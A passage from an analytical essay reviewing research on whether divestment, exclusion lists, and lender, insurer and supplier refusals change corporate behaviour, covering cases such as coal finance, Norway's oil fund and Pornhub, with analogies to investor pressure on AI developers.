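Some funds may have more influence than the average fund. *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) describes a study by Lowry, Wang and Wei that measured how much a fund manager's own fees would rise if a company became more valuable. Managers with more to gain did more research on environmental and social problems and were less likely to sell on bad news. After money shifted between funds in 2016, emissions fell significantly at companies in which these managers had invested heavily, but did not change significantly at companies favored by other responsible funds.

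Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026), in *Influence without Activism*, studied 29 American public pension funds and 5,241 industrial sites between 2010 and 2021 and found a similar effect. They counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled its board or its state's governorship, because Democratic officials tend to care more about carbon emissions. When one state elects a Democratic governor, a company with factories in another state can gain a greener shareholder even if nobody trades its shares.

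When green funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, the company's sites emitted about 3% less over the next four years. Larger stakes held by other public pension funds had no such effect. Green funds owned about 0.9% of the average company, so a one-point rise would more than double their average stake. The link was stronger for funds that talked directly to managers, although green ownership did not lead to more shareholder proposals or votes against directors.

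This result is compatible with what Heath and colleagues found. If an increase of one percentage point cuts emissions by 3%, the increase from 0.27% to 0.33% would cut them by about 0.2%, far too little for their study to detect.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that divestment could backfire, because a green fund that sells its shares passes its influence to a buyer who may care less about the environment. That is plausible, but they studied elections and routine trading, and a public boycott might affect managers differently. The climate benefit is also uncertain, because power companies reduced emissions mainly by generating less electricity, and other companies' plants may have made up the difference.

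### When capital becomes more expensive

Excluding a dirty company could make it dirtier if the exclusion raises its cost of capital. Cleaner equipment often costs a lot at first and pays for itself slowly. For example, a cement maker might consider a $100 million kiln that would save $11 million of fuel a year indefinitely. If its investors want a return of 10% a year, the savings are worth $110 million and the company should buy the kiln. If they want 12%, the savings are worth about $92 million and the company will keep the old one.

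Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, looked for this effect in American companies. They ranked companies by emissions per dollar of sales and compared the dirtiest fifth with the cleanest fifth. According to Powell, when the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, the dirtiest companies emitted 6.2 more tonnes of carbon per million dollars of sales. The cleanest companies' emissions did not change significantly.

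An extra 6.2 tonnes is small compared with what these companies already emit. The dirty company in Hartzmark and Shue's illustration produces 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales, so the increase is less than half of 1%. Exclusion may also raise the cost of capital by much less than a percentage point. If Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of 0.44 basis points is right, the same company would emit about 27 extra kilograms per million dollars of sales.

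Hartzmark and Shue measured how companies respond to changes in their cost of capital, not to exclusion itself. To get enough data, they used many kinds of events that change this cost, such as a slump in a company's industry. A company may be able to end an exclusion by buying cleaner equipment, which would not end a slump. Gormsen and colleagues found that some energy companies require a lower return from renewable projects than from fossil fuel projects, which would protect some clean investment when capital becomes more expensive.

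Investors gave dirty companies little reason to improve. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions, which can amount to little carbon at a company that hardly pollutes. In 2021 the insurer Travelers emitted 33,477 tonnes of carbon, while Martin Marietta, a maker of heavy building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. A 1% cut at Martin Marietta would remove more carbon than eliminating all of Travelers' emissions.

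The 2026 version of the paper also compares avoiding a dirty industry with favoring the cleaner companies in it. In its example, a dirty company and a clean company each have annual sales of $35 billion, and the dirty company's cost of capital is one percentage point higher. Powell reports that total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes if investors avoid the whole industry but fall by 18,326 tonnes if they favor the cleaner company.

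The difference comes from what customers can buy instead. If only the dirty cement maker becomes more expensive, builders can buy from another, so it loses sales. If all cement becomes more expensive, builders can't replace it with other industries' products, so they keep buying almost as much, and the dirty company makes it less cleanly. Both effects are tiny, with emissions falling by about 0.04% of the two companies' combined total in the first case and rising by about 0.18% in the second.

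Customers can also switch between AI developers more easily than they can give up AI, which makes favoring careful developers look better than avoiding the whole industry. A developer that has to pay more for capital might cut safety research before it cuts a product that will soon bring in money. But if exclusion raises the cost of capital as little as most estimates suggest, the developer probably won't cut either.

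### When companies sell the problem

A company can satisfy some exclusion thresholds by selling whatever breaches them. Duchin, Gao and Xu (*Sustainability or Greenwashing*, 2025) studied 888 sales involving 1,105 American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They compared toxic releases at the plants that changed owners with releases at similar plants that didn't. Powell reports that pollution did not fall detectably after the sales, although the study could have detected quite small changes.

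Duchin and colleagues call these plant sales "a cosmetic redrawing of the firm's boundaries". The buyers tended to face less public scrutiny, and many already did business with the seller. After the sales, the sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, and they became about five percentage points less likely to face enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency. Their share prices rose by an average of 2.5% when they announced a sale, and by more if the plant polluted heavily.

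A sale like this would look like a success if we measured only the excluded company's emissions. Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon a year and sells a plant that emits 4 million. Its emissions fall by 40%, but total emissions stay the same. The sale could even do harm if the new owner faces less pressure to clean up.

Selling dirty sites does not explain every improvement in a company's emissions. Kahn and colleagues found no evidence that companies with greener shareholders cut emissions this way. Researchers and investors can check by following each plant after a sale. In AI, a technology company could pass a screen that excludes frontier developers by selling its AI laboratory. The laboratory could go on training the same models for its new owner, so an investor who cared about the danger would need to keep watching it.

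### Banks that stopped lending to coal

In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said its banks supported it well. Three years later he said outside funding was increasingly hard to attract. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied whether banks' coal exit policies had caused such difficulties. It identified 82 banks that published these policies between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt financing.

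The banks' policies differed greatly. The Japanese bank MUFG refused only to finance new coal power plants and mountaintop removal mining. Barclays also set exclusion thresholds for companies that mine coal or burn it for power. From 2020 it would not finance a company that earned more than 50% of its revenue from coal, and the limit would fall to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. This gave a power company several years to replace coal. Among banks that had policies, those with stricter ones cut their coal financing more.

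Green and Vallee compared coal companies of similar size in the same country that had borrowed from different banks between 2009 and 2013. A company was more exposed to strict lending policies if its old banks later adopted them. Because the companies had chosen their banks before the policies existed, the comparison is less likely to confuse a bank's refusal with a company's own decline. Green and Vallee also compared banks lending to the same company in the same year and found that those with strict policies lent less. If the company had simply wanted less money, it would have had no obvious reason to avoid those banks in particular.

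Each standard deviation of exposure to strict policies (a measure of how widely exposure varied) reduced coal companies' annual borrowing by about 20%. Exposed companies did not make up the loss by finding new lenders or selling shares. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year than a plant whose owner had none. For example, if 3% of the unexposed plants closed in a year, about 4.2% of the exposed ones would.

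Emissions fell too, partly because plants closed and partly because the remaining ones emitted less. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the banks' policies prevented 0.62 gigaton (620 million tonnes) of emissions. The 2024 draft's estimate was one gigaton, but it did not subtract emissions from the power stations that replaced the lost electricity.

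This differs from what Hartzmark and Shue found because the coal companies lost access to money, rather than paying a little more for it. A company that pays slightly more may keep its old equipment and pollute more per dollar of sales. If a company can't borrow enough to keep a plant running, the plant closes and its emissions end. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital will shrink a company and its total emissions.

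Other bank refusals achieved much less. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* examined earlier policies against lending to American companies that remove mountaintops to mine coal. Banks adopted these policies at different times, so the study compared banks that had adopted one with banks that hadn't yet. On average, the policies made no meaningful difference to lending or mining. Large banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut their loans. Many banks seem to have announced a policy to improve their image and then kept lending.

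Borrowers can also find other banks when only a few refuse them. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice campaign that pressured some banks to drop certain customers. The customers fully replaced their lost loans.

### Mines that lost their insurance

A coal mine in the United States cannot legally operate without insurance, so insurers that refuse to cover it can shut it down. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2026) used public records requests to obtain mines' insurance certificates, which showed who insured each mine and whether another insurer took over when one left.

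Insurers that adopted policies restricting coal coverage often acted on them. Carradori and colleagues compared insurers covering the same mine and found that such a policy made an insurer 12.7 percentage points less likely to keep covering it, against an average likelihood of 41%. Because the insurers covered the same mine, an accident or a fall in its profits would not explain the difference. Other insurers replaced some of the lost coverage, but about 36% of the relationships that ended were not replaced.

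Carradori and colleagues then compared mines according to the insurers they had at the start of the study. If at least one of those insurers later adopted a coal policy, the mine became 2.8 percentage points more likely to close for good, compared with an average closure rate of 11%. The effect was no greater at mines with poor safety records, so it's unlikely that insurers were simply leaving the most dangerous ones.

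The harm to a mine depended heavily on whether it could find another insurer. Losing an insurer because of a coal policy raised a mine's chance of closing by about six percentage points on average, including mines that found a replacement. The effect was about 12 points when Carradori and colleagues counted only net losses of insurers. The evidence that mines that stayed open produced less coal was weak.

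These refusals reduced harm by closing mines rather than by getting companies to operate more safely. Closing a mine is a success for someone who wants less coal. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that trains fewer models but tests none of them more carefully, which would not be a success for someone who wants better testing.

### Ratings, incidents and thresholds

A company can sometimes keep its investors by improving before they leave. Davani's *The Effects of ESG Ratings on Firms' Financial Decisions* cites a study by Gantchev and colleagues of companies that had environmental or social scandals. The companies improved their policies afterwards, and their response depended on how much their shareholders cared about such issues. This is consistent with managers fearing that investors would sell, but those shareholders might also have complained privately. Better policies also do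 not guarantee better conduct.

Davani's own study examines the effect of a rating threshold. The rating agency MSCI scores companies from 0 to 10 on environmental, social and governance performance, and calls those above about 7.14 "Leaders" and those just below "Average". A company that scores 7.2 is hardly different from one that scores 7.1, so Davani compared companies just above and just below the threshold in the following year. The study covered 3,186 American companies between 2011 and 2019.

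Companies just above the Leader threshold had more investors who practiced responsible investing than those just below it, and believed their capital was cheaper. They raised more of their money from shares and less from debt, but they did not invest more. Scores fell on both sides of the threshold, but less among the Leaders. Davani concludes that the Leaders were trying to keep their label.

The companies just below the threshold had the most to gain from a small improvement, but their scores fell further. One reason may be that MSCI adjusts each company's score for how other companies in its industry perform. A company at 7.1 could improve and still miss the threshold if its rivals improved more. A fixed requirement, such as letting outsiders test every model before release, would give an AI developer a clearer target.

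Davani also describes a study by Berg and colleagues in which companies' governance scores rose after MSCI downgraded their overall rating and fell after an upgrade. Some companies may put in less effort once they have a good rating, so an investor who uses a threshold should keep checking the companies that passed.

If companies were changing to meet a threshold, they should cluster just on the passing side of it. With a limit of 30% of revenue from coal, many companies would be at 29% and few at 31%. That clustering would show that companies cared about the threshold, but researchers would still need to check whether they had burned less coal, sold a mine or bought another business. Davani's comparison works only if companies can't adjust their MSCI scores in this way, because otherwise the ones just above the line would be those that had tried hardest to pass.

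### Why some refusals worked

The table compares five refusals, including the index provider's letter that Heeb and Kölbel studied.

| Refusal | Could companies replace what they lost? | Could they end the refusal by changing? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and coal | Rarely | Sometimes, by reducing coal's share of revenue | Companies borrowed less and closed more plants |
| Insurers and coal mines | Partly | Rarely | More mines closed |
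| Banks and mountaintop mining | Many banks kept lending | Yes, by mining another way | No meaningful change on average |
| Norway's fund | Yes, other investors could buy the shares | Depends on the reason | 14% changed enough to return |
| Index provider's letter | Yes, little money was at stake | Yes, with a promise and then a target | More companies promised to cut emissions |

Companies changed most when they lost something they needed and couldn't replace. Whether the refusal came from a lender or a shareholder mattered less, since banks had a large effect on coal in general and almost none on mountaintop mining. The insurance study also supports this, because mines that could not replace an insurer were the most likely to close.

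Heeb and Kölbel's randomized letter is the best test of giving companies a warning and a demand they can meet, but after one year it had produced only extra promises. None of the coal studies tested whether a warning made a bank's or insurer's refusal more effective. Barclays' falling limits gave companies time to adapt but also threatened them with the loss of a major lender, so it is hard to say how much the warning itself contributed.

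The two coal studies used different records and methods, which makes it less likely that the same mistake produced both results. But coal companies depend heavily on borrowing, and many banks restricted lending to them at about the same time. Green and Vallee found that small companies lost the most financing. A young AI developer that needs a loan for its first data center would be in a similar position, unlike one with as much cash as Anthropic.

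## Coal, cluster munitions and Norway's exclusion list

Hundreds of other investors have used the Norwegian Oil Fund's ethical rules as a guide, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. In November 2025 Norway's parliament stopped the fund from excluding more companies, because the rules might have forced it to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and all three companies rent data centers to AI developers. The fund's history is therefore the closest we have to a test of whether a very large investor would exclude a company central to AI.

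### How the fund excluded a company

Until the suspension, the Council on Ethics investigated companies and gave advice, and Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, made the decisions. The bank had to exclude makers of tobacco, recreational cannabis and banned types of weapon, but it could choose whether to exclude companies for their conduct.

Suppose a news service reported that a clothing factory was keeping its workers' passports. The Council would ask how serious the abuse was, how closely the company was connected to it and whether it was likely to continue. It would write to the company for information and, if it planned to recommend exclusion, send the company a draft for comment. Norges Bank could then exclude the company, engage with it, or place it under observation, which meant keeping the shares while the Council watched the company, normally for four years.

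According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the Council and its nine staff looked into 363 companies that year and recommended excluding 17.

The Council on Ethics has published its own count of what happened from 2015 to 2025.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Excluded on the Council's advice | 88 |
| Placed under observation | 23 |
| Chosen for engagement | 10 |
| Exclusion revoked | 20 |
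| Observation ended | 12 |

Thirteen of the 88 exclusions happened because Norway changed its rules. Norges Bank sometimes overruled the Council, and the Council had wanted to exclude seven of the 23 companies under observation.

Some of the 20 companies had been on the list since before 2015, so 20 divided by 88 is not a success rate. The fund excluded Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers and readmitted it in 2019. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* (2025) attributes the readmission to reforms that followed 15 years of engagement. But American unions and regulators were also pressing Walmart during those years, and they had far more contact with its stores than the fund did.

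Counting reversals also misses companies that changed in time to avoid exclusion. Cecilie Hellestveit, a lawyer who sat on the Council for 11 years and resigned after the suspension, thinks this was the system's main effect. She told Yttredal (*Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?*, 2026) that 90% of the companies the Council contacted offered to fix the problem or pull out.

That figure is one former member's estimate of what companies said, and the Council has found that companies don't always do what they promise. It also drops cases because it finds no grounds for exclusion or because the fund no longer owns the shares. Still, the Council was in touch with about 60 companies a year, or up to 660 different companies over the period. If one in ten of those changed, that would be up to 66 companies, three times the number of reversals. The Council's early letters, like the index provider's letter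 in Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, may have had more effect than the exclusions themselves.

### How Norway tightened its coal rule

When the coal rule began in 2016, its only test was whether coal made up more than 30% of a mining company's or power producer's business. If it did, Norges Bank could exclude the company. This let very large companies keep big coal operations. For example, a company that mined 50 million tonnes of coal a year would have passed if it earned 90% of its income from copper and iron, while a small company whose only business was one coal mine would have failed.

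In 2019 Norway added limits of 20 million tonnes and 10,000 megawatts, which the large mining company would have breached. Norges Bank applied the coal rule without waiting for the Council's advice. By the end of 2025 it had excluded 65 companies under the rule, more than under any other criterion, and placed 11 more under observation.

The bank also considers a company's plans. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's interim rules, a power producer that still gets 35% of its income from coal has a better chance of returning to the fund if it plans to close its coal plants or expand renewable energy. This rewards a company for starting to change, but the bank has to judge whether the plan is serious.

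The tonnage limits did not stop companies from transferring their mines to other owners. The fund excluded Anglo American in May 2020. The following year, Anglo spun off its South African coal mines to its shareholders as a new company, Thungela, and agreed to sell its share of a Colombian mine to Glencore. The mines kept producing. The exclusion was probably not the main reason Anglo gave them up, because it had been cutting back on coal for years and other investors were also pressing it.

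An AI rule based only on shares of revenue would have the same weakness as the 2016 coal rule. Alphabet gets most of its revenue from advertising, so a fund that excluded companies earning at least 30% of their revenue from AI models would exclude Anthropic but could keep Alphabet, even if their models were equally dangerous. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would apply equally to both companies.

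### Three companies that left cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some do not explode at first but kill or injure civilians years later. More than 100 countries have joined a 2008 treaty that bans these weapons, but the United States, Singapore and South Korea have not, so companies there could legally keep making them. Three well-known producers in those countries still stopped after years on investors' exclusion lists.

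Textron, the American maker of Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, announced in August 2016 that it would stop producing its cluster bomb, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Norway's fund had excluded the company since the end of 2008. Textron blamed falling orders and said the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The US military had stopped buying the weapon years earlier, so Textron depended on exports. In May 2016, the US government suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, an important customer, after reports that the bombs had harmed civilians in Yemen.

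Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines, and described itself as a responsible manufacturer of military technology. Norway's fund had excluded the company in 2002 over mines. Singapore had banned exports of cluster munitions in 2008, so the company had already lost its foreign customers for them.

The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha had been on Norway's list since the end of 2007. In 2020 it moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, and gave up control of it. Hanwha wanted to satisfy foreign investors and customers who cared about its social and environmental record. By then it had a large solar panel business with many European customers. The new company continued to make the weapons, which the South Korean military still wanted.

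| Company | Time from Norway's exclusion to exit | What else had changed | What happened to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textron | About 8 years | US orders had ended and exports were blocked | Ended |
| Singapore Technologies Engineering | 13 years | Singapore had banned exports | Ended |
| Hanwha | About 13 years | Its solar business had grown | Moved to another company |

Exclusion probably mattered most to Hanwha, the only one of the three companies whose reasons for leaving the business included pleasing investors. Hanwha's is also the only case where production continued. Textron and Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped after losing most of their customers. The treaty may have helped by making cluster munitions disreputable even in countries that never joined it. Investors' exclusion lists may have added to this, but nobody can say by how much.

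These companies also had little to lose. Textron could stop making one bomb and keep selling aircraft, but Anthropic would have to give up its main business to satisfy an exclusion rule covering all frontier AI developers. Alphabet could satisfy the rule by spinning off its frontier AI business, as Hanwha did with its cluster munitions business.

### Fossil fuels and stigma

The fossil fuel divestment campaign spread from American colleges in the early 2010s. In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury of the University of Oxford argued that its direct financial effect would be small. Even if every university and public pension fund sold its oil and gas shares, other investors would buy them. They expected coal companies to suffer more because fewer people trade their shares.

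Ansar and colleagues expected stigma to do much more damage. A company with a bad enough reputation can lose customers, suppliers and job applicants, and politicians find it easier to pass laws against it. In almost every earlier campaign the researchers reviewed, including those against tobacco and apartheid, campaigners won laws that restricted the targeted companies.

A new law could affect share prices more than divestment. In the earlier example of a $100 share, a rise of one basis point in the required return lowered the price by only 20 cents. If investors came to expect a carbon tax that cut the dividend's growth from 3% to 1% a year, the price would fall to 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.01), or about $71.

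But a law that follows a divestment campaign may have other causes. People divested from tobacco companies because they had learned that smoking kills, and politicians restricted tobacco for the same reason. Campaigns that failed to change any law are also easier to forget, so a review of well-known campaigns will tend to find successes.

Later studies found some support for the political argument. In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, Schifeling and Hoffman analyzed about 42,000 news articles published between 2011 and 2015. They found that as the divestment campaign grew, once-marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention. By making a radical demand, the campaign may have made milder proposals seem reasonable. But the United States still did not pass a national carbon tax.

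The financial effects may also have been larger than Ansar and colleagues expected, at least domestically. Cojoianu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement Impact New Oil and Gas Fundraising?*, studied 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. Oil and gas companies raised less money in countries where more institutions had pledged to divest. However, banks in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policies provided more money to oil and gas companies abroad, which suggests that some of the finance had moved to other countries.

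Stigma can also provoke retaliation. In 2021 Texas barred its cities from doing business with banks that it judged to be boycotting fossil fuel companies, and several large banks stopped handling the cities' bonds. Garrett and Ivanov estimated in *Gas, Guns, and Governments* that the reduced competition would cost Texas borrowers at least $300 million in extra interest on bonds they sold in the first eight months. Texas was willing to make its own cities pay more to protect an important local industry.

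Stigma would do more to make AI safer if campaigners attached it to a specific practice, such as releasing a model that no outsider had tested, rather than to the whole industry. A developer could then escape the stigma by changing the practice, and lawmakers would have something definite to ban. If students instead came to see any job at an AI company as shameful, careful developers would struggle to hire safety researchers, and the developers with the fewest scruples might lose the least.

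### Why Norway suspended exclusions

In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, and sold $2.4 billion of its shares. The Council had found that Israeli forces were using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and a Republican senator suggested retaliatory tariffs on Norway.

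Technology companies looked likely to be excluded next. A United Nations investigator had written that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave the Israeli government access to cloud and AI technology, which it could use for surveillance and military decisions. The Council had also said it was investigating several technology companies. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared the Caterpillar case would become a "template" for excluding them, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

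Stoltenberg's main argument was that the fund is supposed to follow a broad index, not try to pick the best-performing companies. In a speech on October 23 that IPE reported, he said that a fund barred from the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund". The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's yearly budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Stoltenberg warned that selling such companies could threaten the welfare state.

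He also thought the old rules no longer suited the times. Armies now depend on AI and data analysis that civilians use too, which makes it harder to say when a company is contributing to a war crime. He objected to dropping a large company because of a very small part of its business.

Parliament approved the change on November 4 by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Labour government relied on conservative votes because its usual allies on the left opposed the plan. Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, complained that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

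Three days later the finance ministry introduced the interim rules. The Council now sends its findings privately to Norges Bank, which can still sell a company's shares, but only for ordinary investment reasons. A company that ignores the bank no longer risks being put on a public list.

### Whether the technology companies were ever at risk

Hellestveit says the technology holdings were not at risk, and in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) she said the decision to suspend exclusions "had no root in reality". She later told Yttredal that the big technology companies are careful to distance themselves from international crimes. Even if the Council had recommended excluding Microsoft, she expected Norges Bank to refuse in order to preserve the character of the fund. She cited PetroChina, a Chinese oil company that the Council had wanted to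 exclude for corruption. After two rounds of discussion, the bank chose engagement instead.

The old rules did give the bank this freedom. According to the review committee's mandate on the Norwegian government's website, the bank had to consider whether engagement would work better before it excluded a company. But the bank had just excluded Caterpillar, a large American company, on the Council's advice. Stoltenberg claimed only that the rules could lead to the sale of the fund's shares in a technology giant, and the Caterpillar exclusion made that possibility hard to dismiss.

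Hellestveit is probably right that exclusion was unlikely, because the fund had much more money at stake. Its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were worth $103 billion in June 2025, 43 times the value of the Caterpillar shares it sold. Her argument weakens the case for suspending the rules. But if the bank would never have sold Microsoft, the company had little reason to fear the Council, and the fund's strongest sanction had little force against its largest holdings.

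She disagrees more fundamentally with Stoltenberg about companies whose harmful business is small. In her view, judging conduct always means judging a small part of what somebody does, and a court does not excuse a rape because the man behaved well on every other night. This is a good reply if exclusion is meant to avoid complicity. When the aim is to change the company, there is another reason to exclude one whose harmful business is small, which is that it can give that business up cheaply.

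The Council was investigating what customers did with the companies' technology, not AI safety as such. The fund has no criterion for excluding companies that develop dangerous AI carelessly. The closest is a general one for "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". To use it against a frontier developer, the Council would have to argue that careless development violates such a norm even before anyone has been hurt. The guidelines cover future risks, so the Council could make this argument, but no treaty on frontier AI supports it the way the 2008 treaty supports excluding makers of cluster munitions.

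### The proposal to try engagement first

The committee that proposed starting with engagement delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on October 15, 2026. As NHH describes the plan, the Council would still investigate companies, but Norges Bank would decide what to do about them without the Council's recommendation. The fund would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them, and it could invest in some nuclear weapons makers based in countries allied with Norway.

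The plan sounds close to the old rules, which already required the bank to consider engagement. The bigger change may be the other factors the bank has to consider. In the critical opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, Schjerva (2026) writes that the committee wants the bank to consider whether the fund would remain broad and diversified after an exclusion, and how the company's home country might retaliate. Tveitdal (2026) also reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that economic concerns could outweigh ethical ones.

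Schjerva mentions another proposal that could matter for AI, under which the fund would not normally exclude a company because a customer used its generic product to commit serious abuses. A general-purpose AI model or a standard cloud contract might well count as generic, but a targeting system that a company had built for one army presumably would not.

One advantage of engagement is that a fund that keeps its shares also keeps its influence, as Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu's study of green pension funds suggests. But managers are more likely to listen if they believe the fund will otherwise exclude their company. Under the committee's plan, the manager of a small mining company could believe this, but the manager of a company that makes up several percent of the fund could doubt it because of the company's size and Washington's likely reaction.

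*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the government has not yet decided and will hold a public consultation before making its own proposal. The nuclear weapons exception drew the angriest response, including from members of the governing Labour Party. In March 2026 a United Nations working group also criticized the interim rules, saying that removing the option to divest over breaches of international norms was incompatible with UN principles on business and human rights, according to a report for LO, Norway's trade union confederation.

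### Companies too large for an index investor to drop

Selling shares in a very large company exposes an index fund to much more risk than selling shares in a small one. Suppose Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rise by 30 percentage points more than the rest of the market in the year after the fund sells its shares. The fund would miss out on about $31 billion, or 1.6% of its total value in June 2025. If Caterpillar did equally well, the fund would miss out on about $720 million, or 0.04%.

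The fund would gain by the same amounts if the companies did 30 points worse. If their shares are fairly priced, selling them shouldn't reduce the fund's returns by much on average. But its results could differ sharply from the market's in any one year, and a finance minister would have more trouble explaining a loss caused by the country's own ethical rules than one that every investor suffered.

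In Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues' model, however, exclusion lowered the share price of the largest company the most. A broad coalition could therefore put more pressure on Alphabet than on a small company, but each member would take a larger risk by joining. Norway could not exert that pressure alone, since on average it owned only about 1.5% of each company in its portfolio.

Schjerva calls such companies "too big to exclude" and points out that the more powerful a company becomes, the harder it is to use the fund's strongest sanction against it. An exclusion rule that investors enforce only against smaller companies could also make AI less safe. If a fund dropped a small developer for poor testing but kept a large one that tested just as badly, it would be rewarding size. Safety-minded investors might even help the large developer, because they would probably buy its shares with some of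 the money they took out of the small one.

An index investor could make a smaller threat that it would be willing to carry out. It could, for example, announce that it will sell a tenth of its shares in any frontier developer, or any company that owns one, for each year that the company refuses independent safety tests. For Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together, the first sale would have been about $10 billion, and missing 30 percentage points of gains on those shares would have cost the fund about $3 billion, compared with $31 billion if it had sold its whole holding. The first sale would hardly affect the share price, but it would put the refusal on record, and the company would know when the next sale was due.

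Political retaliation is harder to limit in this way. The State Department objected to the sale of $2.4 billion of Caterpillar shares, so it might well object to a $10 billion sale of technology shares. A private pension fund or a church would attract less attention from the US government than a foreign government's fund, but it would own far fewer shares.

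## When suppliers and scientists refused in other fields

Other investors can buy the shares that a fund sells, but a company may have only one or two suppliers for something it needs every day. Scientists can withhold skills and a reputation that are hard to buy. Such refusals have sometimes changed a company's conduct within days, but in several well-known cases the target found a substitute and carried on.

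### Visa, Mastercard and Pornhub

In December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that the pornography site Pornhub was showing videos of rape and underage sex. Visa and Mastercard blocked purchases on the site on December 10, according to Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). Their rules already prohibited payment for illegal material. Visa said its ban would last until it had finished an investigation, which gave Pornhub little idea of what it had to do to restore card payments.

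Four days later, Pornhub deleted the videos of all unverified users. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) report in *Asymmetric content moderation in search markets* that the site had 13.8 million videos on December 9 and 2.9 million on December 16. They compared Pornhub and its sister sites with websites outside the industry and estimated that the purge reduced the group's visits by 37% to 51%.

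Pornhub's changes can't all be attributed to the card companies' withdrawal. The site had banned new uploads from unverified users earlier that week, before the companies withdrew, as BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported. The column, the fear of prosecution or the expectation of losing the cards could each explain that ban. The deletion of millions of existing videos is easier to attribute to the withdrawal because it followed so soon afterward. Pornhub had kept its unverified videos when PayPal stopped serving it a year earlier.

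Visa and Mastercard did not return to Pornhub after the purge. *Visa continues Pornhub ban* (The Express Tribune, 2020) reported that Mastercard had left permanently. Visa soon returned to the group's sites that showed only professional studio films, but its ban on Pornhub was still in force in August 2022. A company that sees this may decide that reform isn't worth the expense. Pornhub still kept an important source of income, because advertisers could pay by card, as The Logic found a year after the ban. Visa and Mastercard suspended those payments only in 2022, after a judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Visa, according to Finextra.

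Some of the harm probably moved to other sites. Within a month, Pornhub and its sister sites were getting 25 to 28 million fewer visits a day. Over six months, large rivals gained 27 to 43 million visits a day, and small sites, many of them malicious, gained 6 to 7 million. The two largest rivals had not reduced their own collections. Visits are a crude measure of harm, since many of the deleted videos were presumably legal. Still, an AI developer that restricts a dangerous feature under pressure could lose users to less careful developers in the same way.

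One useful consequence of the shift was that the European Union put a rival, XNXX, under its stricter rules for very large platforms in 2024 because it had grown so much. Madio and colleagues attribute this to the visitors XNXX gained from Pornhub.

### Amazon, Apple and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives, and some of its users planned and supported the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Within days Amazon Web Services stopped hosting the site. Amazon said it had repeatedly warned Parler about its failure to remove posts that promoted violence, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021).

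The app stores dropped Parler too. Apple gave it 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating posts. Parler offered a temporary task force and a plan "for the time being", and Apple rejected this (Fortune, 2021).

About a week after going offline, Parler used a company called DDoS-Guard to put up a page with a statement from its chief executive. In mid-February it relaunched the network with a new host, SkySilk. By then the board had fired the chief executive, and the site had new guidelines and had promised to remove posts that incited violence, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*.

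Amazon's refusal kept Parler offline for about five weeks, but it may not have changed Parler's rules. Turton (2021) reported in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* that the new host's chief executive defended "the right to private judgment", so SkySilk seems unlikely to have insisted on strict moderation. Apple had more influence over the rules because Parler could replace a web host but not the iPhone's app store. Parler's new guidelines are also weaker evidence of change than Pornhub's deletions, which outsiders could count.

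### Drug makers and executions

American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection have mostly used ordinary hospital drugs. Manufacturers began to object, and in 2011 the European Union restricted exports of drugs for executions. When Pfizer joined the refusal in May 2016, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs opposed this use, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016).

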